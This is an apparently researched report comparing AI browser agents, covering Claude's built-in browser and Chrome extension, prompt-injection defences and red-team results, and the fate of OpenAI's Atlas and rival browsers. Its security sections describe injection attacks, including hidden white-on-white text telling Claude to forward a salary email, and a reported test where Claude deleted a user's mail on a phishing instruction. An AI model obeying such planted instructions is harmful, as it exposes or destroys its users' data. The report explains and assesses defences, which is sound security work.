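A separate browser is safer than an extension if the user signs in to only a few sites in it, because someone who hijacks the agent can then reach fewer accounts. Claude's built-in browser doesn't make the agent harder to hijack, since Anthropic uses the same safeguards there as in the extension. But being able to limit the damage from an attack gives Anthropic a reason, unrelated to Google, to move Claude out of the user's Chrome.

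### What a malicious page can reach

With the extension, Claude works in the user's regular browser. It takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, opening the side panel is enough for Claude to capture the active tab. A bookkeeper who opens the panel while looking at the payroll has shared the payroll with Claude, even if there is no attacker. In the built-in browser, Claude sees only the pages in its own panel. It can't access the bookkeeper's Chrome tabs or saved passwords, and it can't use existing logins unless the bookkeeper imports them.

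Suppose the bookkeeper asks Claude to collect a month's invoices from a supplier's portal, where a criminal has posted a message in white text on a white background. The hidden text tells Claude to open the user's webmail, find the latest email about salaries and forward it to an outside address. If Claude obeys in Chrome, where the bookkeeper is already signed in to webmail, the email goes out. In a built-in browser that holds only the login for the supplier's portal, Claude can obey and still not reach the email, because the webmail asks it to sign in.

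A different hidden instruction would work in either browser, such as one to change the contact details on the supplier account or to copy the invoices into a form on the criminal's own website. Claude would need only the login and the data that the bookkeeper provided for the task. A Cowork session can also include files from the bookkeeper's computer and connectors to other services. If one connector is for email, Claude could forward the salary message through it without opening webmail.

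The separation also weakens as people use the browser, because Claude keeps the logins for later sessions. A bookkeeper might log in to a supplier's site in September, the payroll system in October and the company's bank in November. By then, Claude's browser is logged in to most of the accounts worth keeping from it. Importing cookies can give it the same access in a minute if the user includes those sites.

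A user can get much of the same protection without leaving Chrome. Chrome supports several profiles, each with its own cookies and passwords, and Anthropic recommends using the extension in a profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. An attacker who hijacks Claude in a clean profile can reach about as little as they could in a new built-in browser. But the built-in browser starts out empty for everyone, while a Chrome user has to know about profiles and set one up, which most people probably won't do.

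The built-in browser's weakness is that people are less likely to be watching it. Anthropic advises users to "stay close to tasks with real consequences", but it recommends the built-in browser for work they want to hand off while they do something else. A bookkeeper watching Claude in a Chrome tab might notice it opening webmail during an invoice task and stop it, but one writing a report in another window might not find out until the next day. Anthropic hasn't published anything showing whether exposing fewer accounts makes up for this.

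### How Anthropic tries to stop an attack

Anthropic first trains Claude itself to resist prompt injection. It keeps a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and monitoring of real use. During training, Anthropic puts such attacks into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions look official or urgent. When a new attack works against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library for training the next one. If the training works, Claude reads the hidden text on the supplier's portal but keeps collecting invoices.

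The next safeguard is a set of probes that check web content for signs of an attack before Claude acts on it. Each time Claude opens a page or an email, the probes scan the content, which reaches the model as the result of a tool call. If they find signs of an attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to ask the user before acting. Claude still decides what to do, so it can make the wrong choice even when a probe correctly detects an attack.

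The last safeguard is the classifier that checks each action against the user's request before Claude carries it out. Forwarding an email about salaries is unrelated to collecting invoices, so the classifier should stop it even if Claude and the probes missed the hidden text. It would presumably be less likely to catch an instruction that resembles the task, such as one to fetch a missing invoice from a lookalike website.

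Anthropic calls the combination of probes and classifier "auto mode". The probes examine what comes in and the classifier examines what goes out, so an attacker has to get past both. The probes always run in Cowork, even for users who choose to approve each action by hand.

The built-in browser also asks for permission before Claude acts on a site for the first time, and Anthropic blocks some categories of site entirely. During the 2025 pilot of the extension, these included financial services. In its safety guide for the extension, Anthropic now gives only adult and piracy sites as examples, and says that Claude asks before it opens a financial site. Anthropic therefore may not block Claude from a bank account if the user has imported the bank's cookie.

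### What the tests found

Anthropic measures these defences by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make Claude carry out the attacker's instruction. It has published results in its posts about the extension and in its system cards, the technical reports it releases with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July, a month before the built-in browser, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, a few days after the browser.

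| Test | Design | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts in each test environment | Opus 4.5: 8.0% | Opus 4.5: 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Attacks by professional red-teamers, 129 environments, 10 attempts in each | Opus 4.8: 31.5%; Opus 5: 3.7% | Opus 4.8: 0.08%; Opus 5: 0% |
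| August 2026 | Attacks by professional red-teamers, counting only those that Claude encountered | Opus 4.5: 17.6%; Opus 5: 3.8% | Opus 5: 0%; Fable 5: 0.3% |
| September 2026 | Attacks by professional red-teamers, 110 environments, 10 attempts in each | Fable 5: 6.0%; Fable 5.1: 2.6% | Fable 5: 0.09%; Fable 5.1: 0% |

Anthropic had good reason to start its 2025 pilot with only 1,000 users. In one test, an email supposedly about "mailbox hygiene" said the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude recognised the email as probable phishing. Anthropic also tried four kinds of browser-specific attack, including hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title. The new defences reduced the success rate of those attacks from 35.7 percent to zero. In all of these tests, Claude was acting without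 approval, which was an experimental option at the time.

The attacks changed between the tests in the table, so its figures don't show a single continuous fall from 11.2 percent to zero. By August 2026, Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in the evaluation it had first developed for the pilot, even with the probes and classifier switched off. Anthropic retired that evaluation and moved to stronger attacks. It had also replaced the AI system that judged whether an attack had worked, and had started to test Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (extra reasoning before the model acts), which it had not used in November.

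The results for Opus 4.5 show how much the measured success rate depends on the choice of attacks. In November 2025, the model had an attack success rate of 1.4 percent with the best safeguards Anthropic then had. On the harder test in 2026, with the strongest safeguards from that November, the rate was 16.7 percent. A change in thinking settings may account for some of this twelvefold increase, but the November figure was still far too optimistic as an estimate of the risk of using the extension. The probes of that time hardly helped against the stronger attacks, as the rate without them was 17.6 percent.

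Comparisons within the harder test are more reliable and show a large improvement. Without added safeguards, 3.8 percent of the attacks succeeded against Opus 5, about a fifth of the rate for Opus 4.5. Adding probes and the classifier stopped all of the attacks on Opus 5, but a few still succeeded against Fable 5, then the most capable model Anthropic offered to the general public. Anthropic checked those by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

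According to the system cards, Anthropic chose environments for the July test in which Claude always saw the attack, and a program checked whether it had worked. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.7 percent of their attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in 11 of the 129 environments, or about 9 percent. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Attackers succeeded in 29.7 percent of attempts against Mythos 5, which is stronger than Opus 5 in some areas such as hacking, but in less than 1 percent against Sonnet 5, which is from a cheaper line of models.

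In September, Anthropic found that one of its other safety measures was making Claude easier to hijack. When a classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, it can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. This happened in 11 percent of the attempts in the browser test, but 20 of the 29 attacks that succeeded without the injection safeguards did so against Opus 4.8. The only attack that got past auto mode in that test, against Fable 5, also came after a switch to Opus 4.8.

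None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in the July test, but the true risk may still be above zero. If the attempts had been independent, a true success rate of about 0.2 percent would still have had a 5 percent chance of producing no successes. The uncertainty is larger than that because each environment accounted for ten attempts, so they weren't fully independent. Even a small rate matters because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At 0.2 percent, about two of the agents reading that email would follow its instructions.

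None of these figures is specifically for the built-in browser. Anthropic ran the system card tests in Cowork, but the July test came before the launch, and neither the August post nor the September card separates the built-in browser from the extension. With the same model and safeguards, Claude should be about as easy to fool in either. To measure the benefit of separation, Anthropic would have to test how much an attacker can steal or change after Claude obeys a malicious instruction, with a typical set of logins in each browser, and it hasn't published such a test.

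### Stronger attackers and outside tests

Anthropic developed the attacks in its September browser test against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models, whereas real attackers can refine theirs against the model currently in use. In the same system card, Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones.

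A test of Claude as a programming agent suggests how much the attacker's strength can matter. The security firm Gray Swan built an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without probes, 2.7 percent of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rate on the same scenarios was 90.9 percent without probes and still 18.2 percent with them. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since criminals can't normally train on the exact situation they will attack. The test also didn't include the classifier that checks Claude's actions.

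Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 controlling a whole screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, and safeguards lowered this only to 57.1 percent. An attacker who controls a web page can change the hidden text as often as they like, although repeated failures make it more likely that someone will notice.

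*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), published the day the built-in browser launched, reported that attacks on Claude Code in auto mode succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. A test commissioned by Anthropic found no successful attacks. Claude Code is a different product with different tools, so the figure can't be applied to Cowork's browser. But the result is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic says that Claude in Chrome approves actions through the same mechanism as Claude Code.

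Competitors' browser agents are even harder to judge. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by June 2026 and found that only Anthropic gave a success rate for attacks on a browser agent. OpenAI had published one for connectors, and Google had published none for prompt injection. So a user choosing between Claude's browser and Gemini in Chrome can't compare how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic's numbers look alarming partly because the other three developers haven't published equivalent ones.

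Gray Swan compares models from several companies on attacks collected through public competitions. In the version Anthropic reported in September, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2 percent against the best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent against most others. The scenarios cover programming, software tool use and control of a whole screen, with no separate result for browsers. The results are therefore good evidence that Claude resists injected instructions better than other models, but weaker evidence about any particular browser product.

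(Anthropic has continued to improve its models since then. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), from 22 September, the company describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.)

### Can anyone make a browser agent safe?

Some security experts think the whole approach is a mistake. Two days before the extension's pilot was announced, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote that he expected the entire idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". On the day of the announcement, he called Anthropic's figure of 11.2 percent a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be a good idea to release such a product without completely reliable protection. He also credited Anthropic with being more open about the danger than anyone else he had seen.

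Willison objects that a defence that usually works isn't good enough in security, because attackers can look for the cases where it fails. He also argues that ordinary users can't be expected to make good decisions about a risk like this one. Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 relied heavily on such decisions, since users had to choose which sites to allow and to confirm risky actions.

Anthropic has accepted much of the first part of Willison's argument. In its November 2025 post, which doesn't mention him, it wrote that a success rate of 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. Unlike Willison, Anthropic thinks it can release an agent with some remaining risk, provided it keeps finding new attacks and adding defences. In the same post, it opened the extension to all Max subscribers.

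By the summer of 2026 some observers had become much more hopeful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the zero in the July system card, but explained that the result depended on auto mode. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, security researcher Schneier (2026) wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific ones.

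One commenter disputed the first half of this. The commenter granted that current models may always be open to some confusion, because they take in trusted and untrusted text as a single stream, but thought a different design might avoid the problem. Nobody has yet shown that such a design works in a browser agent. Until someone does, the evidence best fits Schneier's view that the 2026 models are much harder to hijack, but that a determined attacker with a new method can probably still do it.

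That makes the second part of Willison's objection more important, and the built-in browser only partly addresses it. Installing Claude no longer gives it access to every account a new user has in Chrome, which is an improvement for people who never think about security. But users still decide which logins to add, so the protection depends on the kind of judgement Willison doubts people can make. Automatic approval, an experimental option when Willison wrote, is now the default in the extension, so there may be no person checking if the classifier misses something.

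In its safety guide, Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases, messages and changes to data. For the extension, its warning about financial, medical and personal data also covers legal documents and work accounts with sensitive company data.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the uses Anthropic recommends. The company suggests the extension for updating customer records, which normally contain other people's personal data, and for working through an inbox, which could contain anything on the list. The built-in browser is easier to use within the guidelines, because a bookkeeper can sign in to one supplier's portal without signing in to the bank or payroll. But even an invoice can show a sole trader's home address and bank details.

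## Why did OpenAI close its own browser and return to Chrome?

OpenAI closed ChatGPT Atlas after less than ten months, mainly because it wanted one desktop app instead of several, and probably also because too few people were willing to change browsers. OpenAI gave up on replacing Chrome, but Atlas's replacements include two of its own browsers, one in its desktop app and one on its servers, as well as an extension that puts ChatGPT in Chrome.

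### A browser with ChatGPT at the centre

Unlike Anthropic, which has never made a complete browser to replace the one people already use, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas for Macs on 21 October 2025. OpenAI argued in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that a person's work, tools and context come together in the browser, so a browser with ChatGPT in it would be a step towards a "super-assistant". It expected most web use to happen through agents eventually. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of a "once-a-decade opportunity" to rethink the browser, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025).

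Atlas, OpenAI's attempt to replace Chrome, used code from Chromium, which Google mostly writes. Investors still took the browser as bad news for Google. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) reported that Alphabet's shares fell 3.6 percent on the news and closed down 2.2 percent, at $251.34. Shares in Apple and Microsoft, which also make browsers, ended the day roughly unchanged.

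Oreskovic saw Atlas as a threat to Google's search engine as well as to Chrome. The box in the middle of Atlas's home page worked as a chatbot, a search engine and an address bar, so a question typed there went to ChatGPT. But according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, users could make Google their default search engine from 18 November, and in January OpenAI added an automatic mode that chose between ChatGPT and Google for each query. OpenAI didn't explain either change, but presumably some users missed Google's results.

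Atlas's agent mode was a preview for paying subscribers. It worked in the user's own browsing session, including on sites where they were already signed in, unless they chose to run it logged out. OpenAI didn't let the agent download files, run code or use saved passwords. A bookkeeper could have asked it to find a month's invoices on a supplier's site, but not to save them to the computer. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalled that in its tests the agent usually stopped early, after a few minutes.

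Some reviewers doubted from the start that many people would switch to Atlas. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* described the first version as "mostly just Chrome" and found no good answer to why someone wouldn't keep using ChatGPT in the browser they already had. The BBC's *ChatGPT's new browser has potential, if you're willing to pay* pointed out that people are used to browsing for free, while Atlas needed a subscription to work at full capacity.

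OpenAI still put a lot of work into the browser, listing 17 updates in the first 20 weeks. Many of them covered features people already had in their old browsers, such as tab groups, a better downloads menu and reliable typing in Korean and Japanese. A company that wants to replace someone's browser has to get all of these right before the AI features matter.

### From Codex to ChatGPT Work

While Atlas was still available, OpenAI gave Codex, its agent for programmers, separate ways to use the web. On 16 April 2026, it added a browser to the Codex desktop app. This browser was mostly for viewing websites that the programmer was still building, and users could comment on a page to show Codex what to change. In *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to expand the feature until Codex could "fully command the browser".

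On 7 May, OpenAI released the Codex extension for Chrome. Codex could already control a user's whole screen, and OpenAI had noticed that the most common tasks took place in a browser, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension* (2026). The extension let Codex work in several Chrome tabs in the background while the user carried on in others. Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* reported that the extension was available everywhere except the EU and the UK, which OpenAI promised to add soon.

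OpenAI built the extension for Chrome even though it had by then owned a browser for more than six months. The most likely reason is that Codex users had their logins in Chrome. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Codex to Google Chrome*, OpenAI said the extension would help with tools such as customer databases, dashboards and documents, which people normally have to sign in to.

The larger change came on 9 July, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks, and merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app. It also announced the end of Atlas near the bottom of the post introducing these changes, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Atlas stopped working on 9 August.

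OpenAI offered three other ways to use the web with ChatGPT:

- The desktop app gained a built-in browser on 9 July. It has tabs, downloads, a password manager and support for extensions. The app runs on Windows as well as Macs and is available on every plan, including the free one, whereas Atlas never got beyond the Mac.
- ChatGPT Work gained a cloud browser, which OpenAI rolled out gradually in July to paid plans other than Go, its cheapest. At first it could open only public pages, and a task stopped if the site required a login or a payment. Since 25 August users have been able to sign in to sites there.
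- From 9 July, OpenAI's Chrome extension let people use ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar, beside the page they were reading. By August, as OpenAI explained in its guide, ChatGPT could also work on the page from there, for instance by changing the filters on a dashboard or filling in a form.

OpenAI never fully left Chrome. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* dates its ChatGPT extension to 2024, a year before Atlas. On 30 July, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could answer questions in the Chrome sidebar about YouTube videos, highlighted text and several open tabs at once. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* found the result almost identical to Google's own Gemini in Chrome, apart from the model.

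The cloud browser was the least finished of the three. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* tested the new sign-in in late August and couldn't get it to work at all from Safari on a Mac. Some sites refused the login, and at other times the screen froze when the user had to take over. On an iPhone, ChatGPT signed in to two sites and collected the data. Both logins then worked from the Mac too, because the session is on OpenAI's computer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* noted as a drawback that the session remains there after the task ends. Users can clear it in the settings.

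OpenAI released its built-in browser in the same week in July that Anthropic released the one in Claude Code. Both companies had started with a tool for programmers to check their own websites, then opened it to the rest of the web and offered it to office workers. Anthropic's August launch looks less like a campaign against Google because OpenAI, which had no comparable partnership with Google to protect, had just done nearly the same thing.

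### Which tasks go to Chrome

OpenAI divides the work mainly by whether a task needs the user's logins. According to OpenAI, Codex uses a plugin if the service has one. It uses Chrome for sites where the user is signed in, such as Gmail, LinkedIn, Salesforce or a company's internal tools. For public pages and a programmer's own test sites, OpenAI recommends trying the built-in browser first, which keeps that work out of the user's Chrome profile. Codex can switch between these tools during a task, and users can choose Chrome by typing "@Chrome" in the request.

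Anthropic also prefers direct links and also keeps Chrome for work on pages the user has open. The two companies differ most on jobs that need a login but don't need the user:

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Use a service that has a direct link | Plugin | Connector |
| Read public pages | Built-in browser | Built-in browser, unless the user already has the extension |
| Work on a page the user has open and is signed in to | Chrome extension | Chrome extension |
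| Take over a job on a site that needs a login | Chrome extension or, since 25 August, the cloud browser | Built-in browser, with a new or imported login |

Anthropic suggests its built-in browser for jobs like the bookkeeper's invoices. The bookkeeper could also sign in to the supplier's site in OpenAI's built-in browser, but OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may suggest Chrome instead if the extension can use an existing session there. OpenAI therefore sends more of the signed-in work on the user's own computer to Chrome than Anthropic does. OpenAI's alternative to Chrome for such work is its cloud browser.

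Voorhees drew the contrast differently, describing Codex's browser as a tool for developers and Cowork's as one for general web tasks. That was true of the Codex browser in April, but the two products were closer than this suggests by the time Cowork got its browser, because since July OpenAI had also been promoting the built-in browser in its desktop app for market research, comparing sources and editing files in Google Workspace.

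### The reasons for closing Atlas

The best-documented reason is that OpenAI decided to have fewer products. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company would combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in a desktop "superapp". Neowin's *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex* quoted a memo in which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company was spreading its efforts "across too many apps and stacks". Simo also warned that OpenAI had become "distracted by side quests" and that Anthropic's growing popularity should be a "wake-up call", according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*. OpenAI later closed its video app, Sora, and shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT.

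The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI had been updating Atlas almost every week, but the browser's release notes list nothing after 10 March, four months before OpenAI announced the closure. OpenAI may have shipped security fixes without listing them, but it seems to have stopped adding features in the same month that the superapp plan became public.

The plan doesn't explain why OpenAI closed Atlas, since it could have built the superapp around the browser. It chose Codex, its programming tool, instead. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, told reporters in April, speaking of the superapp, that OpenAI was "evolving it out of Codex" (eWeek, *OpenAI Expands Codex Into AI ‘Super-App’ for Millions of Developers*). Codex had more than 4 million weekly users in May, eight times as many as at the start of the year, and more than 5 million in July. Over a million of those were using it for work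 other than software development, so office workers were already adopting it.

OpenAI published no such figure for Atlas when it announced the closure, and there is no reliable public count of its users. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) projects 25 million to 100 million "potential users" for 2026, but this doesn't measure actual use. Companies tend to publish numbers they are proud of, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that Atlas had few users.

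Other signs suggest that people were reluctant to switch. OpenAI offered users higher limits in Atlas for up to seven days if they made it their default browser, an incentive it probably would not have needed if they were already switching. *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas* quotes James Sun of OpenAI thanking Atlas users for having taken "a leap of faith on a new browser". MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) inferred from the closure that the idea of chatting with a browser had not been very compelling.

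But Atlas never had a fair test of its appeal, because most computer users couldn't install it. At launch OpenAI promised versions for Windows, iPhones and Android "soon", but it released none of them. Atlas may have had few users partly because it ran only on Macs, and OpenAI may not have released it elsewhere because Mac users showed too little interest. Without usage figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether low use was a cause or a result of Atlas staying on the Mac.

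OpenAI explains the closure by saying it learned from Atlas and applied the lessons elsewhere. Some of this is easy to believe, since ChatGPT can download files in the new built-in browser and, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT Work can keep working on a project for hours. But these improvements don't explain why OpenAI closed Atlas, because it could have made them there too.

Security probably wasn't the main reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) mentioned that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' credentials. However, OpenAI didn't cite this as a reason for closing Atlas, and an agent in a Chrome extension can still reach the user's signed-in accounts. OpenAI did tell users not to stay on a browser that might no longer receive security updates, but that risk was a result of the decision to close it.

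The Next Web described the closure as a bet that people will spend their time in the assistant rather than the browser. That seems right, and it explains why OpenAI could drop Atlas while building more browser features than before. If ChatGPT is the product, OpenAI only has to provide a browser when a task requires one, and users don't have to choose it over Chrome.

### Moving out of Atlas

OpenAI gave Atlas users about 30 days to save their data. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explained how to export bookmarks to a file and gave step-by-step instructions for importing it into Chrome. Open tabs and browsing history didn't move automatically. By the autumn, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* also directed users to Google Password Manager if they had exported their passwords. Chrome is the only other browser OpenAI names on either page.

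Logins were harder to transfer. Atlas users had been able to import cookies from Chrome since January, but OpenAI's instructions for moving them the other way were confusing. In July it promised export options for cookies "where available", but further down the same page it told users that they couldn't import cookies or active sessions into another browser. It later advised users to sign in to each site again.

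OpenAI recommended the ChatGPT desktop app for agent tasks, but it didn't explain on either page how to move bookmarks into the app's built-in browser. It evidently expected people to do their everyday browsing elsewhere. For those who followed its instructions, that meant Chrome, where address bar searches normally go to Google rather than to ChatGPT, which Atlas had used.

The built-in browser has since become more like an ordinary one. At the end of July, OpenAI added address suggestions as the user types and a way to reopen pages from the browsing history. These additions support the argument Bonifacic (2026) made three weeks earlier, in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, that OpenAI was changing its strategy and not leaving the browser market.

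OpenAI has also continued to move work off the user's computer. On 29 September, it began offering some subscribers "dots", agents that keep working on a goal between conversations, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can continue when the user's laptop is shut and Chrome is closed.

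## Can an AI company still win users with a whole browser?

An AI company can still win some users with a whole browser, but no newcomer has shown that it can win enough to threaten Chrome. Perplexity's Comet has probably come closest, with a reported audience in the tens of millions. Comet and the other AI browsers that have outlasted Atlas now belong to businesses that can make money even if most people stay in Chrome.

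### Comet goes from $200 a month to free

Perplexity released Comet for Windows and Mac on 9 July 2025, three months before OpenAI launched Atlas. *AI startups believe Google's Chrome is vulnerable* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that several startups at the time thought AI gave them a chance to take users from Google. Perplexity also needed a new product. By then, the big AI labs all offered AI search, Perplexity's original business, according to Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (2026).

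Comet's assistant opens in a panel beside the page. It answers questions about the page, summarises it and can move through websites for the user. Nicoud's *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*, written for IBM's newsletter, gave an early account of these abilities. At that point only subscribers to Perplexity's $200-a-month Max plan could use Comet, and people on a waiting list were to be invited later.

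In October 2025 Perplexity made its Comet browser free worldwide. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had set a goal of "tens to hundreds of millions" of users in 2026, according to The Keyword. The company could not have reached that goal by charging $200 a month. Free users got the assistant in the side panel. According to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser now free*, people would have little reason to switch browsers unless Comet's agent worked reliably and saved them time.

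Perplexity said that millions had joined the waiting list for Comet and that people with early access asked six to eighteen times as many questions as before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity's Comet Browser Now Available to All*. These are the company's own figures, and people who pay $200 a month or join a waiting list for a browser are a poor guide to what other people will do.

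Comet's phone versions took longer. The encyclopedia article *Comet (browser)* dates the Android version to 20 November 2025 and the iPhone version to 18 March 2026. Perplexity had been talking to phone makers since at least July 2025 about making Comet a default app, according to EMARKETER's *Comet Trends & Statistics*, citing Reuters.

### The offer for Chrome

Perplexity also tried to get Chrome's users much more quickly by buying the browser. In August 2025 it offered Google $34.5 billion in cash. A US court had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the judge, Amit Mehta, was deciding whether to make it sell Chrome as part of the remedy.

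The price was well above what Perplexity was worth, so outside investors would have had to supply most of the money. Perplexity promised to keep Chromium open source and to leave Google as Chrome's default search engine. But Google hadn't put Chrome up for sale, and the offer failed after Mehta decided in early September not to force a sale.

Thurrott's *It Looks Like Atlassian is Going to Ruin Dia for Everyone* called Perplexity's bid for Chrome hilarious and mentioned that the company had apparently also tried to buy Brave and The Browser Company, which makes the Dia browser. The Chrome bid got Perplexity a lot of publicity, which may have been part of the aim. Still, three attempts to buy a browser or its maker suggest that Perplexity knew how hard it would be to win users one at a time.

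### How Perplexity earns money from Comet

Browsers have traditionally made money from searches and advertisements, which earn little per user and so require a huge audience. In February 2026, four months after making Comet free, Perplexity dropped advertising and its attempt to become a mass consumer service, according to Sacra, which put its audience at about 100 million monthly users across all its products.

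Perplexity now depends much more on people who pay for work done by its agent, Computer, which Sacra compares directly with Claude Cowork. Perplexity has built Computer into Comet's assistant, and in September 2026 it began requiring Computer credits for browser control, which lets the assistant operate websites. In *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, Cubbins (2026) reported a backlash from Pro subscribers, who were already paying Perplexity every month.

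The likely reason is cost. An agent has to call a model at every step of a task, and Perplexity runs its agent on many other companies' models, including OpenAI's, according to Airefs, a vendor that publishes statistics on AI search. Perplexity therefore has its own browser but relies on competitors for much of the AI in it. Until August, Anthropic had the reverse problem with Cowork, which used Anthropic's own model but worked in Google's browser.

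Charging for browser control also weakens the case for switching to Comet. Browsing in Comet is still free, but the feature that most distinguished it from an ordinary browser now costs extra. Chrome users who subscribe to Google's AI Pro plan can use Chrome's agent without switching browsers.

Perplexity's annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) passed $750 million by August 2026, up from less than $250 million at the start of the year, according to Reuters figures cited by Airefs (2026). Those figures cover the whole company, so they don't show whether Comet pays for itself.

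Perplexity was still developing Comet in October, when an update added support for Apple's folding iPhone, as Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*. But Amazon has sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping agent, and Perplexity also faces a class action, which Chen (2026) reported on 30 November in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*.

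Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even if the user has turned off access to browsing history and never opens the assistant. Full addresses can contain search terms or document names. If the allegation is true, the harm is greater because Comet is a whole browser, which people use for banking, medical matters and private reading. The same fault in a built-in browser would expose only the pages the user or agent opened there.

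### Edge, Dia and Opera Neon

Microsoft already had Edge, which comes with Windows, so it didn't have to find users for an AI browser. In July 2025 it began testing Copilot Mode, a setting that let its AI assistant, Copilot, compare information across open tabs. Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026) confirms that the company retired Copilot Mode on 13 May 2026. Microsoft moved the features into Edge itself.

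Most of those features only read and explain. With permission, Copilot can look through a user's tabs and browsing history, or discuss what is on the screen by voice. Microsoft gives these reading features away to make Edge more attractive, but it uses the agent that acts on pages to sell its office subscription. The agent had been in a limited preview as Copilot Actions and became Browse with Copilot in May. It is available only on computers in the United States to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers, and even they have usage limits.

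The Browser Company, a New York startup, made a well-liked browser called Arc before Dia, which has an AI chat at its centre. Atlassian, which sells work-management software such as Jira, agreed in September 2025 to buy the startup for about $610 million in cash. The deal closed on 20 October, according to Atlassian (2025), the day before OpenAI launched Atlas.

When it announced the purchase, Atlassian argued that existing browsers were made for reading and watching, while most tabs open during a working day are jobs to finish. A year later its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, was still making the same distinction. "We're building a doer, not a browser," he said (Cubbins, 2026). Thurrott had predicted that Atlassian would ruin Dia for ordinary users, and the company does seem to have stopped pursuing people who just want to surf the web.

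Dia's browser is free, but its AI features cost $20 or $100 a month. The paid plans apply to most new Mac users, while existing users keep their access for now, according to Tabbit (2026), a rival that checked the terms in late October. Many of the features Dia added that autumn were direct connections to services such as Outlook, Figma and Dropbox, which let its chat fetch information without clicking through their websites. Atlassian can also benefit beyond Dia's own revenue, because a browser that connects automatically to Jira gives companies another reason to keep paying for Jira.

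Opera, a Norwegian company that has made browsers since the 1990s, opened Neon to the public in December 2025. Neon is a separate browser with a monthly fee. Opera says subscribers get models from Google and OpenAI, as well as agents that can book a trip, build a website or research a question.

Neon is a small experiment for Opera, whose business is healthy. Opera (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $178.1 million, 25 percent more than a year earlier, and its third-quarter results were at the top of its forecast range. Most of Opera's users pay nothing, and the company earns money from advertisements and searches. For its other browsers, Opera has also promoted a "bring your own AI" approach, which MarketBeat describes as a way to profit from AI without paying for the models' computing.

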